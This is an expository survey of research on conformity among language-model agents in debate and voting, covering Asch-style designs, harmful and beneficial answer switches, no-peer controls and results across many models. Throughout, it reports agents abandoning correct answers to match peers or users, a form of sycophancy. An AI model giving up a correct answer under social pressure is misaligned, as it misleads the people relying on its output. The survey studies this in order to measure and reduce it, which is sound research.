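# Conformity and collective persuasion among language-model agents in debate and voting

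## How agents debate and vote, and what it means to conform

Conformity among language-model agents means that an agent drops its own answer and adopts the one its peers gave because they gave it. An agent here is one running instance of a large language model, the kind of text-predicting program behind ChatGPT. Each agent answers a question and may read the answers of other agents, its peers. Developers often put one question to several agents because they expect the group to answer more reliably than any single member, partly because the agents can correct each other. But reading each other's answers can also spread mistakes. An agent that was right on its own can read three wrong replies and adopt their answer, and the group then agrees on an error that some of its members had avoided.

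### Debate and voting

Voting is simpler than debate. In a majority vote, each agent answers alone, and a program returns the most frequent answer. A panel is a set of agents that votes this way. The agents may all be copies of one model, since models normally pick each next word with some randomness and several runs on a hard question can produce different answers. Voting can correct independent errors because agents that go wrong for unrelated reasons tend to give different wrong answers, while those that are right give the same one.

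Debate lets the agents read each other before the count. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out the now standard version, and Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, spell it out in steps:

1. In round 0 each agent receives the question alone and writes an answer with its reasoning.
2. In round 1 a program copies the other agents' replies into each agent's prompt, together with the question and the agent's own earlier reply, and asks for an updated answer. If the replies are too long, a further model call first summarises them.
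3. Later rounds repeat this with the newest replies. All agents write at the same time, so each responds to what the others wrote one round earlier.
4. After the last round a majority vote over the final answers decides.

In step 2, Wynn and colleagues ask the agent to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and to examine its own solution along with theirs, but their prompt does not require it to agree.

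Du and colleagues mostly ran three agents for two rounds. In their example, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, which makes 175 + 140 + 280 = 595 gems. One agent answered 595 immediately. Another made a mistake in its equation and answered 225. After reading the first agent's working, it accepted the 140 rubies but still miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. It reached 595 one round later. A vote could not have corrected this agent's answer, because voting only picks among answers that agents have already given. Du and colleagues also report questions that every agent initially got wrong but the group answered correctly after debate. With the ChatGPT models of 2023, accuracy on arithmetic expressions was 67.0 per cent for one agent, 69.0 for a majority vote and 81.8 for debate.

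*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes debate and voting in one notation. In it, y(i, t) is the answer of agent i in round t, and V is the rule that returns the most frequent answer. A debate of T rounds among N agents returns V(y(1, T), …, y(N, T)), and voting is the case T = 0. An experimenter can therefore count the agents' first answers, let the same agents debate, and count again. The difference between the two counts shows what reading each other's replies contributed. On the paper's benchmarks, voting alone accounted for most of the gain. The notation does not specify which agents read which replies. In the fully connected form every agent sees every reply, in a sparse form each agent sees only those of a few neighbours, and in a centralised form one agent gathers the replies and writes the update.

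Du and colleagues noticed early on that their agents were rather "agreeable". They tentatively attributed this to instruction tuning or to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give replies that people rate highly. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. Social psychologists also study people who agree too readily, and much of the research on conformity in language models borrows its experimental design from their work.

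### Asch's lines, and two reasons for giving way

In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) seated seven to nine male college students in a classroom and showed them a card with one line and a card with three, one of which was the same length as the single line. Each student in turn said aloud which line matched. All but one of the students were confederates working for Asch. The real subject sat near the end of the row, so he heard most of the others answer before he did. On 12 of the 18 trials, called the critical trials, the confederates all named the same wrong line. On the other six they answered correctly to avoid suspicion.

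People who match such lines alone err less than 1 per cent of the time. Asch's 123 subjects went along with the wrong majority in 36.8 per cent of their critical judgments, but they varied widely. About a quarter never yielded, while some yielded nearly every time. The result has held up fairly well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern and found an error rate of 33 per cent, or 25 per cent when they paid for correct answers. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 strict replications with an average error rate of 25 per cent.

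Asch then varied the size of the majority and whether anyone else dissented from it. Subjects made errors 3.6 per cent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 per cent against two and 31.8 per cent against three. Adding more opponents made little difference (31.2 per cent against fifteen). When one partner gave the correct answer, errors fell to a quarter of their usual level. Language-model researchers use the term "ally" for a peer who states the correct answer while the other peers state a wrong one. In Asch's experiment, errors also fell, to 9 per cent, when one confederate disagreed with the majority by giving an even worse answer.

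In the interviews afterwards, some of those who had yielded said they had decided "I am wrong, they are right." Others had gone along "not to spoil your results." Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, also from 1955, named these two kinds of influence. Informational influence leads a person to accept what others report as evidence about reality. Normative influence leads a person to meet others' expectations, whether to be liked, to avoid ridicule or out of obligation, and it can affect someone who privately disbelieves what the others say.

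Deutsch and Gerard varied the social setting but kept the same line-judging task. Students who sat face to face with the confederates averaged 7.08 errors in the confederates' direction over two series of 12 critical trials each. Students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button averaged 5.92. A third group, also behind partitions, averaged 12.47 after the experimenters told them that they formed a team and that the most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. The lines were no harder to judge, so the increase from 5.92 to 12.47 looks like normative influence, and seven of the fifteen students in the team group spontaneously mentioned an obligation to the others. Yet even 5.92 errors is more than people make when they judge alone. Deutsch and Gerard's explanation is that other people's judgments are usually decent evidence. They compare the situation to one in which a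 trusted measuring instrument contradicts one's eyes, where one might well revise one's judgment without seeking anyone's approval.

Informational influence applies fairly easily to language models. An agent that is unsure and reads four peers who agree may have good reason to change its answer. Normative influence is harder to identify, since an agent in a debate has no ridicule to fear. The nearest equivalent is a habit of agreeing left over from training. With human subjects, researchers can estimate the share of each influence by comparing public and private responses, though *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* discusses weaknesses in this method. It is less obvious what would count as a private answer from a language model.

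### Conformity, persuasion and sycophancy

The experiment in *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) closely follows Asch's design. When a model is asked alone for the oldest college in Cambridge, it correctly answers Peterhouse. The experimenters then place it last in a written dialogue in which every earlier participant has named King's College, and the model answers King's too. The other participants are scripted peers, meaning that the experimenters wrote their messages in advance, so the pressure is the same each time. In a live debate, every agent is a running model and reads what the others have just written.

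In the simplest version of that test, the scripted peers give only their answers, so the model has no argument to weigh and the test measures conformity. Persuasion is a change of answer caused by the reasons a peer offers, as when the agent with 225 gems followed the other's working. A debate message can contain both an answer and reasons, so an observer who sees only that the agent changed its answer cannot tell which one caused the change. *Not All Flips Are Conformity (2026)* therefore gives the same GPT-4o agents the same questions in three separate calls: one with the peers' positions only, one with their positions and reasoning, and one with neither, which simply invites the agent to reconsider. The last is a no-peer control for answers that an agent would have changed anyway.

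Sycophancy is giving up one's own answer to agree with a user. Unlike conformity to peer agents, it involves pressure from a single party whom assistant models learn to satisfy during training. Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters. *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models (2026)* argues that it matters little, and that conformity is "scaled sycophancy" in which the group amplifies the same signal. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, argue separately that when models give in to users, much of it is due to uncertainty rather than sycophancy, and they cite Deutsch and Gerard for the human parallel.

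### Harmful and beneficial switches

A switch is harmful when an agent changes a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing its peers' responses, and beneficial when it changes a wrong answer to a correct one. Suppose five agents debate the Cambridge question, each reads all the others' responses, and three start out wrong.

| Agent | Round 0 | What its four peers said | Round 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
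| 1 | Peterhouse | 1 Peterhouse, 3 King's | Peterhouse | none |
| 2 | Peterhouse | 1 Peterhouse, 3 King's | King's | harmful switch |
| 3 | King's | 2 Peterhouse, 2 King's | Peterhouse | beneficial switch |
| 4 | King's | 2 Peterhouse, 2 King's | King's | none |
| 5 | King's | 2 Peterhouse, 2 King's | King's | none |

Two of the five agents changed their minds during the round, but accuracy stayed at two out of five, and King's won the vote both before and after. If only agent 3 had switched, Peterhouse would have won by three votes to two. The third column shows that a wrong majority puts more pressure on the correct agents than they put on it, because each correct agent reads three opponents and one ally, while each wrong agent reads two opponents and two allies.

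In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) define the corresponding rates as conditional probabilities. The harmful rate is the probability that the final answer is wrong given that the first was correct, here one in two. The beneficial rate is the probability that the final answer is correct given that the first was wrong, here one in three. Because the rates have different denominators, a group that starts out mostly right can lose accuracy even when its beneficial rate is higher.

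The conformity rate is narrower than the harmful rate, because it counts only switches from a correct answer to the wrong answer the peers gave. An agent that switched from Peterhouse to Trinity, which its peers had not suggested, would have made a harmful switch without conforming. Resistance is the rate at which an agent keeps a correct answer when its peers are wrong, and receptivity is the rate at which it accepts a correct answer from its peers. An agent that never changed its answer would have perfect resistance and no receptivity, so debate could not improve its answers.

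### What a test on one agent can measure

A single-agent test is any measurement on one model at a time, with no other model running. Four kinds matter here.

The most common measure is solo accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly without seeing anyone else's answer. It is the figure in most benchmark tables, and it determines how many agents can be expected to start a debate with the correct answer.

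Another form of conformity is yielding to a user. Guo and colleagues first ask a model the same question many times to see whether its answers vary. They then let it choose among four options, suggest a fifth, which is always wrong, and offer the model the chance to switch. On economics questions, their seven models, including GPT-5.4, switched on average in 10.1 per cent of cases where the repeated answers had been unanimous and in 37.6 per cent where they had varied.

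Tests of whether a model yields to scripted peers descend directly from Asch's experiment. Qu and colleagues have the model answer, show it one-line replies from six invented peers, and ask again. Across four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the harmful rate was 15.6 per cent when three peers were right and the other three each gave a different wrong answer, and 62.9 per cent when all six agreed on one wrong answer. In their test the model can still see its first answer, whereas Zhu and colleagues start a fresh dialogue without it. This may matter, because Deutsch and Gerard's face-to-face subjects made only 1.67 errors if they had first written their judgment down, compared with 7.08 if they had not. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier (2026)*, which covers 23 models, reports that conformity to a unanimous wrong group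 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, ranges from 3.4 per cent for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to 83.7 per cent for DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models (2026)* reports that every frontier model it tested conformed, markedly when the suggested answer was close to the model's own and hardly at all when it was far away.

All of these tests sample a few situations. The most complete measurement is the full response curve, which gives the model's probability of each answer for every mix of peer answers it could meet. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) measure a simple case in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*. They give a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a claim about tomorrow's temperature in Boston and tell it that k of its 10 peers have accepted the claim and the rest have expressed no view.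 They record the probability that the model adopts the claim for each k from 0 to 10. The eleven points form an S-shaped curve, which they summarise by its threshold, the k at which adoption becomes more likely than not. For one plausible claim, the threshold was 3 when the peers were experts and 9.4 when they were unreliable. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) had earlier plotted a similar curve, showing an agent's probability of favouring an option against the average opinion of its group.

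*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that meet in pairs. Each agent picks one of two words, and both score if the words match. The researchers recorded the probability that the model would pick each word for every possible memory of recent meetings. This was feasible because there were only two words and the memory was short. Six peers choosing among four options can produce 84 different tallies, even before their order, wording or reasons vary.

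Asch ended his article by asking how consistent people are across "situations which differ in content and structure", and developers now face a practical version of that question. They can run all four tests on a model in an afternoon, but they cannot try out every group the model might join. They need to know whether the test results predict how the model will behave when live peers argue back, and whether they predict what the group will decide. These are separate questions, because a model could behave consistently from test to test and still form groups whose decisions nobody had foreseen. Flint and colleagues start from the premise that groups of agents have dynamics that single-agent evaluations do not capture, yet they simulate those groups from stored probabilities measured on one model at a time.

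## Measuring conformity apart from ordinary changes of answer

Language models often change their answers when nobody has disagreed with them. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) gave maths problems to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, and then told it "Think again" nine times. Accuracy fell from 40.7 per cent to a low of 30.1 per cent, though the model received no new information or opinions. When the researchers repeated the question nine times instead, accuracy moved by at most 2.8 points, so the request to reconsider seems to have caused most of the drop.

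A debate prompt asks agents to reconsider their answers, so some of them would change their answers even without seeing their peers' replies. Counting every change as conformity therefore overstates the peers' influence. A control that makes the same request without showing the peers' replies can correct the count.

### Three calls from one starting point

Hao, Wu and colleagues ran such a control in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, using five copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, as agents. The agents first answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and disagreed on 1,048 of them. They disagreed even though the researchers had set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Commercial model services can still give different results for the same request at that setting, as the AI company Thinking Machines points out in *Defeating Nondeterminism in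 LLM Inference*. Eight of the disputed questions lacked later data, which left 1,040 questions and, with five agents each, 5,200 agent-question pairs.

For every pair, the researchers made the three calls from the same round 0 answer. The first call included nothing from peers, the second included the four peers' answers, and the third included the peers' reasoning as well. Each prompt contains the agent's earlier answer and a request to reconsider it, with no mention of a majority or of how reliable the peers are. The agent never sees its own earlier reasoning, so in the third call it reads only the four peers' arguments, which may bias its answer in that call somewhat towards theirs.

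With the peers' answers in view, 2,436 of the 5,200 pairs changed, or 46.9 per cent. With no peers, 1,923 changed, or 37.0 per cent. The two groups only partly overlap. In all, 1,342 pairs changed in both calls, 1,094 changed only when the peers' answers were there, and 581 changed only when they were not. Subtracting one rate from the other gives about 10 per cent, which is too simple an estimate of the changes peers caused, because it offsets the 581 against the 1,094 and so leaves out more than half of the changes that appeared only with peers.

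Hao and colleagues instead set aside every pair whose answer changed in the no-peer call, which leaves 5,200 − 1,923 = 3,277 stable pairs. When peers' answers were shown, 960 of these pairs switched to an answer that a peer had given. The researchers call this share, 960 / 3,277 or 29.3 per cent, the strict-conformity rate. It is well below the raw 46.9 per cent and well above the 10 per cent from subtraction.

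| What the pair did | Pairs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed with no peers | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Stable alone, adopted a peer's answer on seeing the answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Adopted a peer's answer only on seeing the reasons | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Other changes | 143 | | | |
| Never changed | 1,687 | | | |

The 29.3 per cent is still not a clean measure of peer influence, because it relies on a single no-peer call. Hao and colleagues note that this can miss conformity in agents whose answers vary from call to call. It can also overstate conformity. An agent with an even chance of changing its answer will keep it in the no-peer call half the time, and may then change it in the next call for reasons unrelated to its peers. Because the peers are copies of the same model, they tend to give the same answers as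 the agent, so a spontaneous change will often match one of theirs. Several no-peer calls per pair would show how much of the 29.3 per cent is ordinary instability.

Scripted peers avoid the second problem because the experimenter can have them name an answer the agent was unlikely to reach by itself. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, agents that gave up a correct answer mostly moved to the option the group had named. If the group had only made them less sure of their answer, their new answers would have been spread across the remaining options.

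The timing of a change can also help separate conformity from ordinary changes of answer. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) forced agents to answer before they had written any reasoning, then compared that early answer with their final one. When Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer in debate, the early answer already showed the change in 65.4 per cent of cases, compared with 22.3 per cent when it reflected without peers. The gap was also pronounced in a Gemma model but weaker in a Llama model. Agents that change their answer after reading their peers have therefore often settled on the new one before they start to reason, whereas changes made without peers mostly arise during the reasoning.

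A long prompt might also make a model change its answer, whatever the prompt contains. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) therefore uses two controls. In one, agents revise their answers without seeing peer replies, and in the other they read peers' reasoning about unrelated problems. In this study, agents that corrected themselves in isolation did better than identical agents in unguided debate.

### How much the no-peer rate varies

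The no-peer rate differs widely between models. Hao and colleagues repeated the experiment with two newer models, testing each on the questions its own copies had disagreed about. The last two rows of the table below are calculated from their counts.

| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-question pairs | 5,200 | 705 | 1,685 |
| Changed with no peers | 37.0% | 11.9% | 74.1% |
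| Stable alone, then adopted a peer's answer, as a share of stable pairs | 29.3% | 21.9% | 38.7% |
| The same pairs as a share of all pairs | 18.5% | 19.3% | 10.0% |

Qwen3-Plus looks the most conformist of the three models if one divides by the stable pairs, but the least conformist if one divides by all pairs, because so few of its answers were stable that peers had little to change. It also changed its answers less often when it could see its peers' answers (47.8 per cent) than when it could not (74.1 per cent). Hao and colleagues suggest that reading other answers may have constrained a model whose answers are otherwise very unstable. One can infer almost nothing about such a model's conformity from its raw rate of change.

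The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answer. On the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o changed 8.8 per cent of its answers when asked to "answer this question again" and 16.7 per cent when asked to "reconsider" it. Three fresh calls that did not mention any earlier answer disagreed with each other in 22.4 per cent of comparisons, so showing the model its own answer apparently makes it more likely to keep that answer.

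In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had their main model, Gemma 3 12B, choose between two possible latitudes for a city, read advice from an invented second model, and choose again. On some trials the prompt showed the model's first choice, and on others it showed "xx" instead. Averaged over all kinds of advice, the model changed its choice 13.1 per cent of the time when the prompt showed its first choice and 32.5 per cent when it did not. When the prompt showed the first choice and the advice was blank, the model never changed its choice.

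A no-peer rate can therefore range from zero to about three quarters, depending on the model, the request and what the agent can see, so an experimenter cannot use a figure from another study. The control has to use the same model, questions and prompt as the debate, and leave out only the peers.

### What the peers added to the group's answer

The no-peer call also provides a fairer test of whether debate is worthwhile. On the disputed questions, the GPT-4o agents were right 36.9 per cent of the time in round 0. Individual accuracy rose to 42.2 per cent when they reconsidered alone, 44.5 per cent when they saw their peers' answers and 45.9 per cent when they also saw the reasons. Reconsidering alone therefore produced more than half of the apparent benefit of debate.

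For the majority vote, the exchange added nothing.

| Method, over all 4,900 questions | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75.1% | 700 |
| Vote on the round 0 answers | 76.2% | 3,500 |
| Vote after each agent reconsiders alone | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Vote after agents see peers' answers | 77.2% | 4,522 |
| Vote after agents see answers and reasons | 77.35% | 7,019 |

The full exchange used 57 per cent more tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes, which developers usually pay for) than private reconsideration and reached the same accuracy. Compared with reconsidering alone, it turned 107 wrong majorities into right ones and 107 right majorities into wrong ones. Individual agents had improved, but a corrected agent changes the vote only if the group was already close to choosing the right answer. Without the no-peer condition, the researchers would have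 credited debate with a gain of 1.1 points over voting.

The result covers one round among identical agents, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Agents built on different models might learn more from each other. Still, the result fits the finding in *Debate or Vote* that most of the gain from debate comes from the vote, and it quantifies the rest.

### Asking one question many times

You need to ask a model the same question repeatedly without peers to get a better estimate of how steady its answer is, because a single call provides little evidence. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou asked each question a hundred times under each condition. They tested six current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in October 2026, using ten sentences with a missing word in the style of an American college entrance exam. One sentence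 describes a student who has studied for weeks and still has a feeling of ____ when she sees trigonometry problems.

The model first fills in the blank a hundred times. The words that appear in at least five of the replies are its preferred words. Another model then supplies words that never appeared, some close in meaning to the favourite, some partly similar and some far from it. The first model then answers a multiple-choice question with two of these words and two fillers a hundred times alone. Finally, it answers the same question a hundred times after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants all chose whichever of the two words it had picked less often alone. The conformity shift is s(n) − s(0), where s(0) is the share of trials in which the model picks that word when answering alone and s(n) is the share after n participants have endorsed it.

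GPT-6 Sol, for example, never chose "anxiety" over "dread" when alone. It chose "anxiety" in 22 per cent of trials after one participant had done so, in 96 per cent after five, and in 68 per cent after ten. With ten participants, the average shift was 49 points when both words were among a model's preferred ones, 30 for a close word that the model had never produced, 24 for a partly similar word, and zero for words far in meaning. For pairs of preferred words, this shift ranged from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash.

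This method avoids the instability that "Think again" produces, because the prompt neither mentions an earlier answer nor asks the model to reconsider. With a hundred trials on each side, the researchers can also test whether a shift is larger than chance would produce. The models chose a filler in only 583 of nearly 198,000 trials, so their answers were moving between the participants' word and its rival rather than scattering.

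A model can also move away from its peers' answer. One model chose "deserted" over "empty" to describe a poorly attended gallery in 43 per cent of trials when it answered alone, but in 2 per cent after five participants had chosen "deserted". Only two questions showed a significant decrease of this kind, but a test that counts only switches towards the peers would not have detected them.

However, the method measures only net movement. If some trials move towards the peers and others away from them, as the 1,094 and 581 pairs did in GPT-4o, the shift is only the difference between the two. Also, none of the plausible words for a sentence is wrong, so a shift from "dread" to "anxiety" is neither harmful nor beneficial. The experiment shows that frontier models of late 2026 still conform when the alternative is plausible to them, but it doesn't measure how often conforming leads them to abandon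 a correct answer.

### Is it easier to mislead an agent or to correct it?

Developers who let agents read each other's answers hope that beneficial switches will outweigh harmful ones. Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether they do. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. Hao and colleagues find beneficial switches more frequent than harmful ones, provided a correct peer is present and the agents being compared have equal support. Much of the disagreement comes from the different baselines and denominators the two groups used.

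Qu and colleagues use their mixed condition as the baseline for both rates. In that condition, three of the six scripted peers are right and the other three are split between different wrong answers. Unanimously wrong peers raise the harmful rate by 47.3 points, from 15.6 to 62.9 per cent, while unanimously correct peers raise the beneficial rate by only 18.8 points, from 32.7 to 51.5 per cent.

But the mixed condition already favours the correct answer, which has three votes against one for each rival. This helps to keep the harmful rate low, because an agent that started out right has three others agreeing with it. It also raises the beneficial rate before the main test begins, because the majority already pushes an agent that started out wrong towards the correct answer. The two increases differ by 28.5 points, and 17.1 of those points are the difference between the two starting rates.

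With unanimous peers, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5 per cent of its correct answers and corrected 98.2 per cent of its wrong ones. Yet its harmful rate rose by 91.4 points and its beneficial rate by only 42.6, because the beneficial rate started at 55.6 per cent and could rise by at most 44.4 points. In Mistral-7B the beneficial rate rose more than the harmful one (15.5 points against 9.6), contrary to the paper's main finding. The Llama-3.1-8B results do support that finding, since unanimous peers misled the model in 79.6 per cent of cases and corrected it in 59.0 per cent.

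Qu and colleagues did not ask the models again without peers. In their closest control, six peers all said they were unsure, and 25.3 per cent of answers still changed. A month later, *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026), by two of the three researchers, included a plain request to double-check the answer. It used the same pool of questions and tested six open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

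| | Harmful rate | Beneficial rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues: mixed peers | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| Qu and colleagues: six peers agree | 62.9% | 51.5% |
| Increase | 47.3 points | 18.8 points |
| Hu and Qu: asked again, no peers | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Hu and Qu: six named peers agree | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| Increase | 56.5 points | 55.8 points |

The asymmetry almost disappears when measured against a no-peer baseline. Hu and Qu had the peers name the wrong option that the model found most plausible, while the earlier paper used a random one. With a random wrong option, the harmful rate was 61.2 per cent, slightly below the beneficial rate, so the choice of wrong answer does not seem to explain the difference between the papers' results. The papers also differ in which models they tested and how they read the answers, so the baseline may not explain everything. But it explains enough that "easier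 to mislead than to correct" should not be used as a general statement about these models.

In the same experiment, six lines that stated the wrong answer without naming any speaker produced a harmful rate of 66.5 per cent, about the same as six named peers. Even when a good no-peer control rules out ordinary instability, a change of answer may therefore be mostly a response to the repeated text rather than to the peers.

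Hao and colleagues' result depends on whether adoptions are compared as counts or as rates. Of the agents that held their answer in the no-peer call, 1,466 had started out right and 1,811 wrong. After they saw their peers' answers, there were 295 harmful adoptions and 349 beneficial ones, so by count the peers did more good than harm. As shares of the agents that started right and wrong, respectively, the two are almost equal, at 20.1 and 19.3 per cent.

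These rates are not quite comparable. Every agent with a correct answer on a disputed question had at least one wrong peer, whereas 891 of the 1,811 wrong agents had no correct peer and so could not copy the right answer. Leaving them out gives a beneficial rate of 349 / 920, or 37.9 per cent. But this figure exaggerates the advantage of correction, because the correct agents tended to have more peers agreeing with them, which helped keep them from switching. Of the correct agents, 52 per cent had the support of three of their four peers, compared with 29 per cent of the wrong agents that had a correct peer. Hao and colleagues therefore compare agents with the same number of supporters and average the results using the same weights for both groups. The harmful rate is then 24.4 per cent and the beneficial rate 33.1 per cent.

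That average conceals a reversal:

| Peers who share the agent's first answer | Harmful rate | Beneficial rate, with at least one correct peer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 68.4% | 60.1% |
| 1 of 4 | 41.6% | 47.9% |
| 2 of 4 | 22.4% | 34.0% |
| 3 of 4 | 6.3% | 18.9% |

An agent with no supporters was easier to mislead than to correct. Qu and colleagues also left the agent without supporters, by making its peers unanimous. When the agents could also read reasons, the gap in the top row widened to 95.9 against 75.8 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because a wrong agent with no supporters may face one correct peer and three who are wrong in other ways, rather than a group united behind the correct answer. The row also covers only 98 correct agents and 178 wrong ones.

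Results from other models add little certainty about whether adoptions help more often than they harm. Hao and colleagues found at least as many beneficial adoptions as harmful ones in all eight combinations of model and benchmark they tried, but the margin was often tiny (40 against 39 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on MMLU-Pro), and only the main GPT-4o result is statistically distinguishable from an even split. In live debates, Wynn and colleagues saw more answers go from correct to incorrect than the reverse. Such counts depend heavily on how many agents start out right. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) reports a "harmful-revision rate" with yet another denominator, all changed answers, so the rate can fall because agents are misled less often or because they are corrected more often.

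Question difficulty is harder to deal with than any of this. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that they measure harmful switches on questions the model could answer and beneficial switches on questions it could not, and the second group is probably harder. Two further results from Hao and colleagues show how much the choice of questions can distort a comparison. On disputed questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, it ended up right in 89.2 per cent of cases when three of four scripted peers gave the correct answer. On questions it had answered correctly, it gave up its answer in only 5.05 per cent of cases when three of four scripted peers gave the same wrong one. The first rate is about eighteen times the second, but this doesn't show that GPT-4o is eighteen times easier to correct than to mislead, because all five copies had agreed from the start on most of the questions in the second set,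 and the model had little reason to doubt its answer.

A fairer test would use questions that a model answers correctly in about half of repeated trials. Agents that started right and agents that started wrong would then face the same questions with similar uncertainty, and scripted peers could push equally hard toward right and wrong answers. The disputed questions in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* come closer to this than the earlier designs, so its result deserves some weight for GPT-4o. For models in general, the evidence so far does not favour either direction.

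## What makes one agent yield: numbers, allies, difficulty, identity and repetition

With scripted peers, an experimenter can change one feature of a group at a time and see how much more often an agent gives in. Zafar Hussain and Kristoffer Nielbo did this in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, collecting more than a million answers from 23 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The models came from 19 families, had 14 to 70 billion parameters and dated from 2023 to 2026.

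Each model first answered three sets of questions alone. MMLU and GPQA are multiple-choice, while SimpleQA asks for a short fact. Hussain and Nielbo then repeated the questions the model had answered correctly, this time listing other AI assistants' answers underneath, in lines such as "I believe it is A". The model had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. The table gives the average conformity rate in each condition.

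| Peers | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three wrong, one correct | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong, each "absolutely certain" | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong, each with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

### How many peers it takes

A single wrong peer had about half the effect of four wrong peers on MMLU and about two thirds of the effect on GPQA. Asch's subjects, by contrast, rarely gave way to a lone opponent. Hussain and Nielbo had no control that repeated the question without peers, so part of the first peer's effect on the models may be ordinary instability in their answers.

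The newest frontier models also respond to a single peer. In the word-choice experiment by Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, one invented participant shifted answers by 22 points on average when both words were among the model's preferred ones. This was nearly half the shift that ten participants produced. The average changed by less than 3 points between five and ten participants. They suggest, but did not test, that a few agents could steer such a model through a series of small, plausible steps more easily than a crowd could push it to an implausible answer.

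Other models keep yielding more as the group grows. In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) gave visual versions of Asch's task to 12 open models that accept images and have 3 to 34 billion parameters. In the easiest version, the model sees a reference colour and two coloured squares and says which square matches. They used only images for which the model, when alone, chose the correct square with a probability of 1, then told it that other participants had chosen the wrong one. In most models, the probability of a wrong answer rose steadily as the number of participants increased to ten, in some cases almost to 1. In a few of the larger models, it levelled off after three or four participants, as it does in people.

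### Questions an agent cannot check

The type of question mattered more than the number of peers. One wrong peer overturned 42.5 per cent of correct answers on SimpleQA, nearly twice the share that four wrong peers overturned on MMLU. Within SimpleQA, four wrong peers overturned 77.5 per cent of correct numerical answers, 74.4 per cent of correct dates and 59.8 per cent of correct names of people. Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, conformity fell steeply as the models' accuracy in the subject rose (a correlation of −0.92, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Hussain and Nielbo argue that models yield most when they have no independent way to check an answer. For example, a model can check a calculation by redoing it but has to rely on memory for a date.

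Lucky guesses complicate this explanation, because there is little reason for a model to keep a guess. Random guesses among four options are wrong three times as often as they are right, so there should be about a third as many lucky guesses as wrong answers. For a model with accuracy a, lucky guesses then make up (1 − a) / (3a) of the correct answers. That is about 12 per cent at the models' average accuracy on MMLU, but 57 per cent on GPQA, where their accuracy was only 36.9 per cent.

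To correct for this, Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at the correct answers a model had kept against one wrong peer, since it was more likely to know those. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7 per cent of them on MMLU and 34.4 per cent on GPQA. They overturned 73.4 and 84.0 per cent, respectively, of the remaining correct answers. The correction is rough because it discards answers that the model knew but gave up easily, and includes guesses that the model happened to keep. Still, it suggests that guessing explains a good part, but not all, of the high rate on GPQA.

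More accurate models also yielded less. The correlation was −0.64 on MMLU and −0.49 on GPQA, and correcting for guessing weakened it only slightly. On SimpleQA it was weak (−0.17), perhaps because knowing many facts does not help a model check any particular one. Size made no difference, with a correlation of 0.01 on MMLU between conformity and the number of parameters a model uses for each word.

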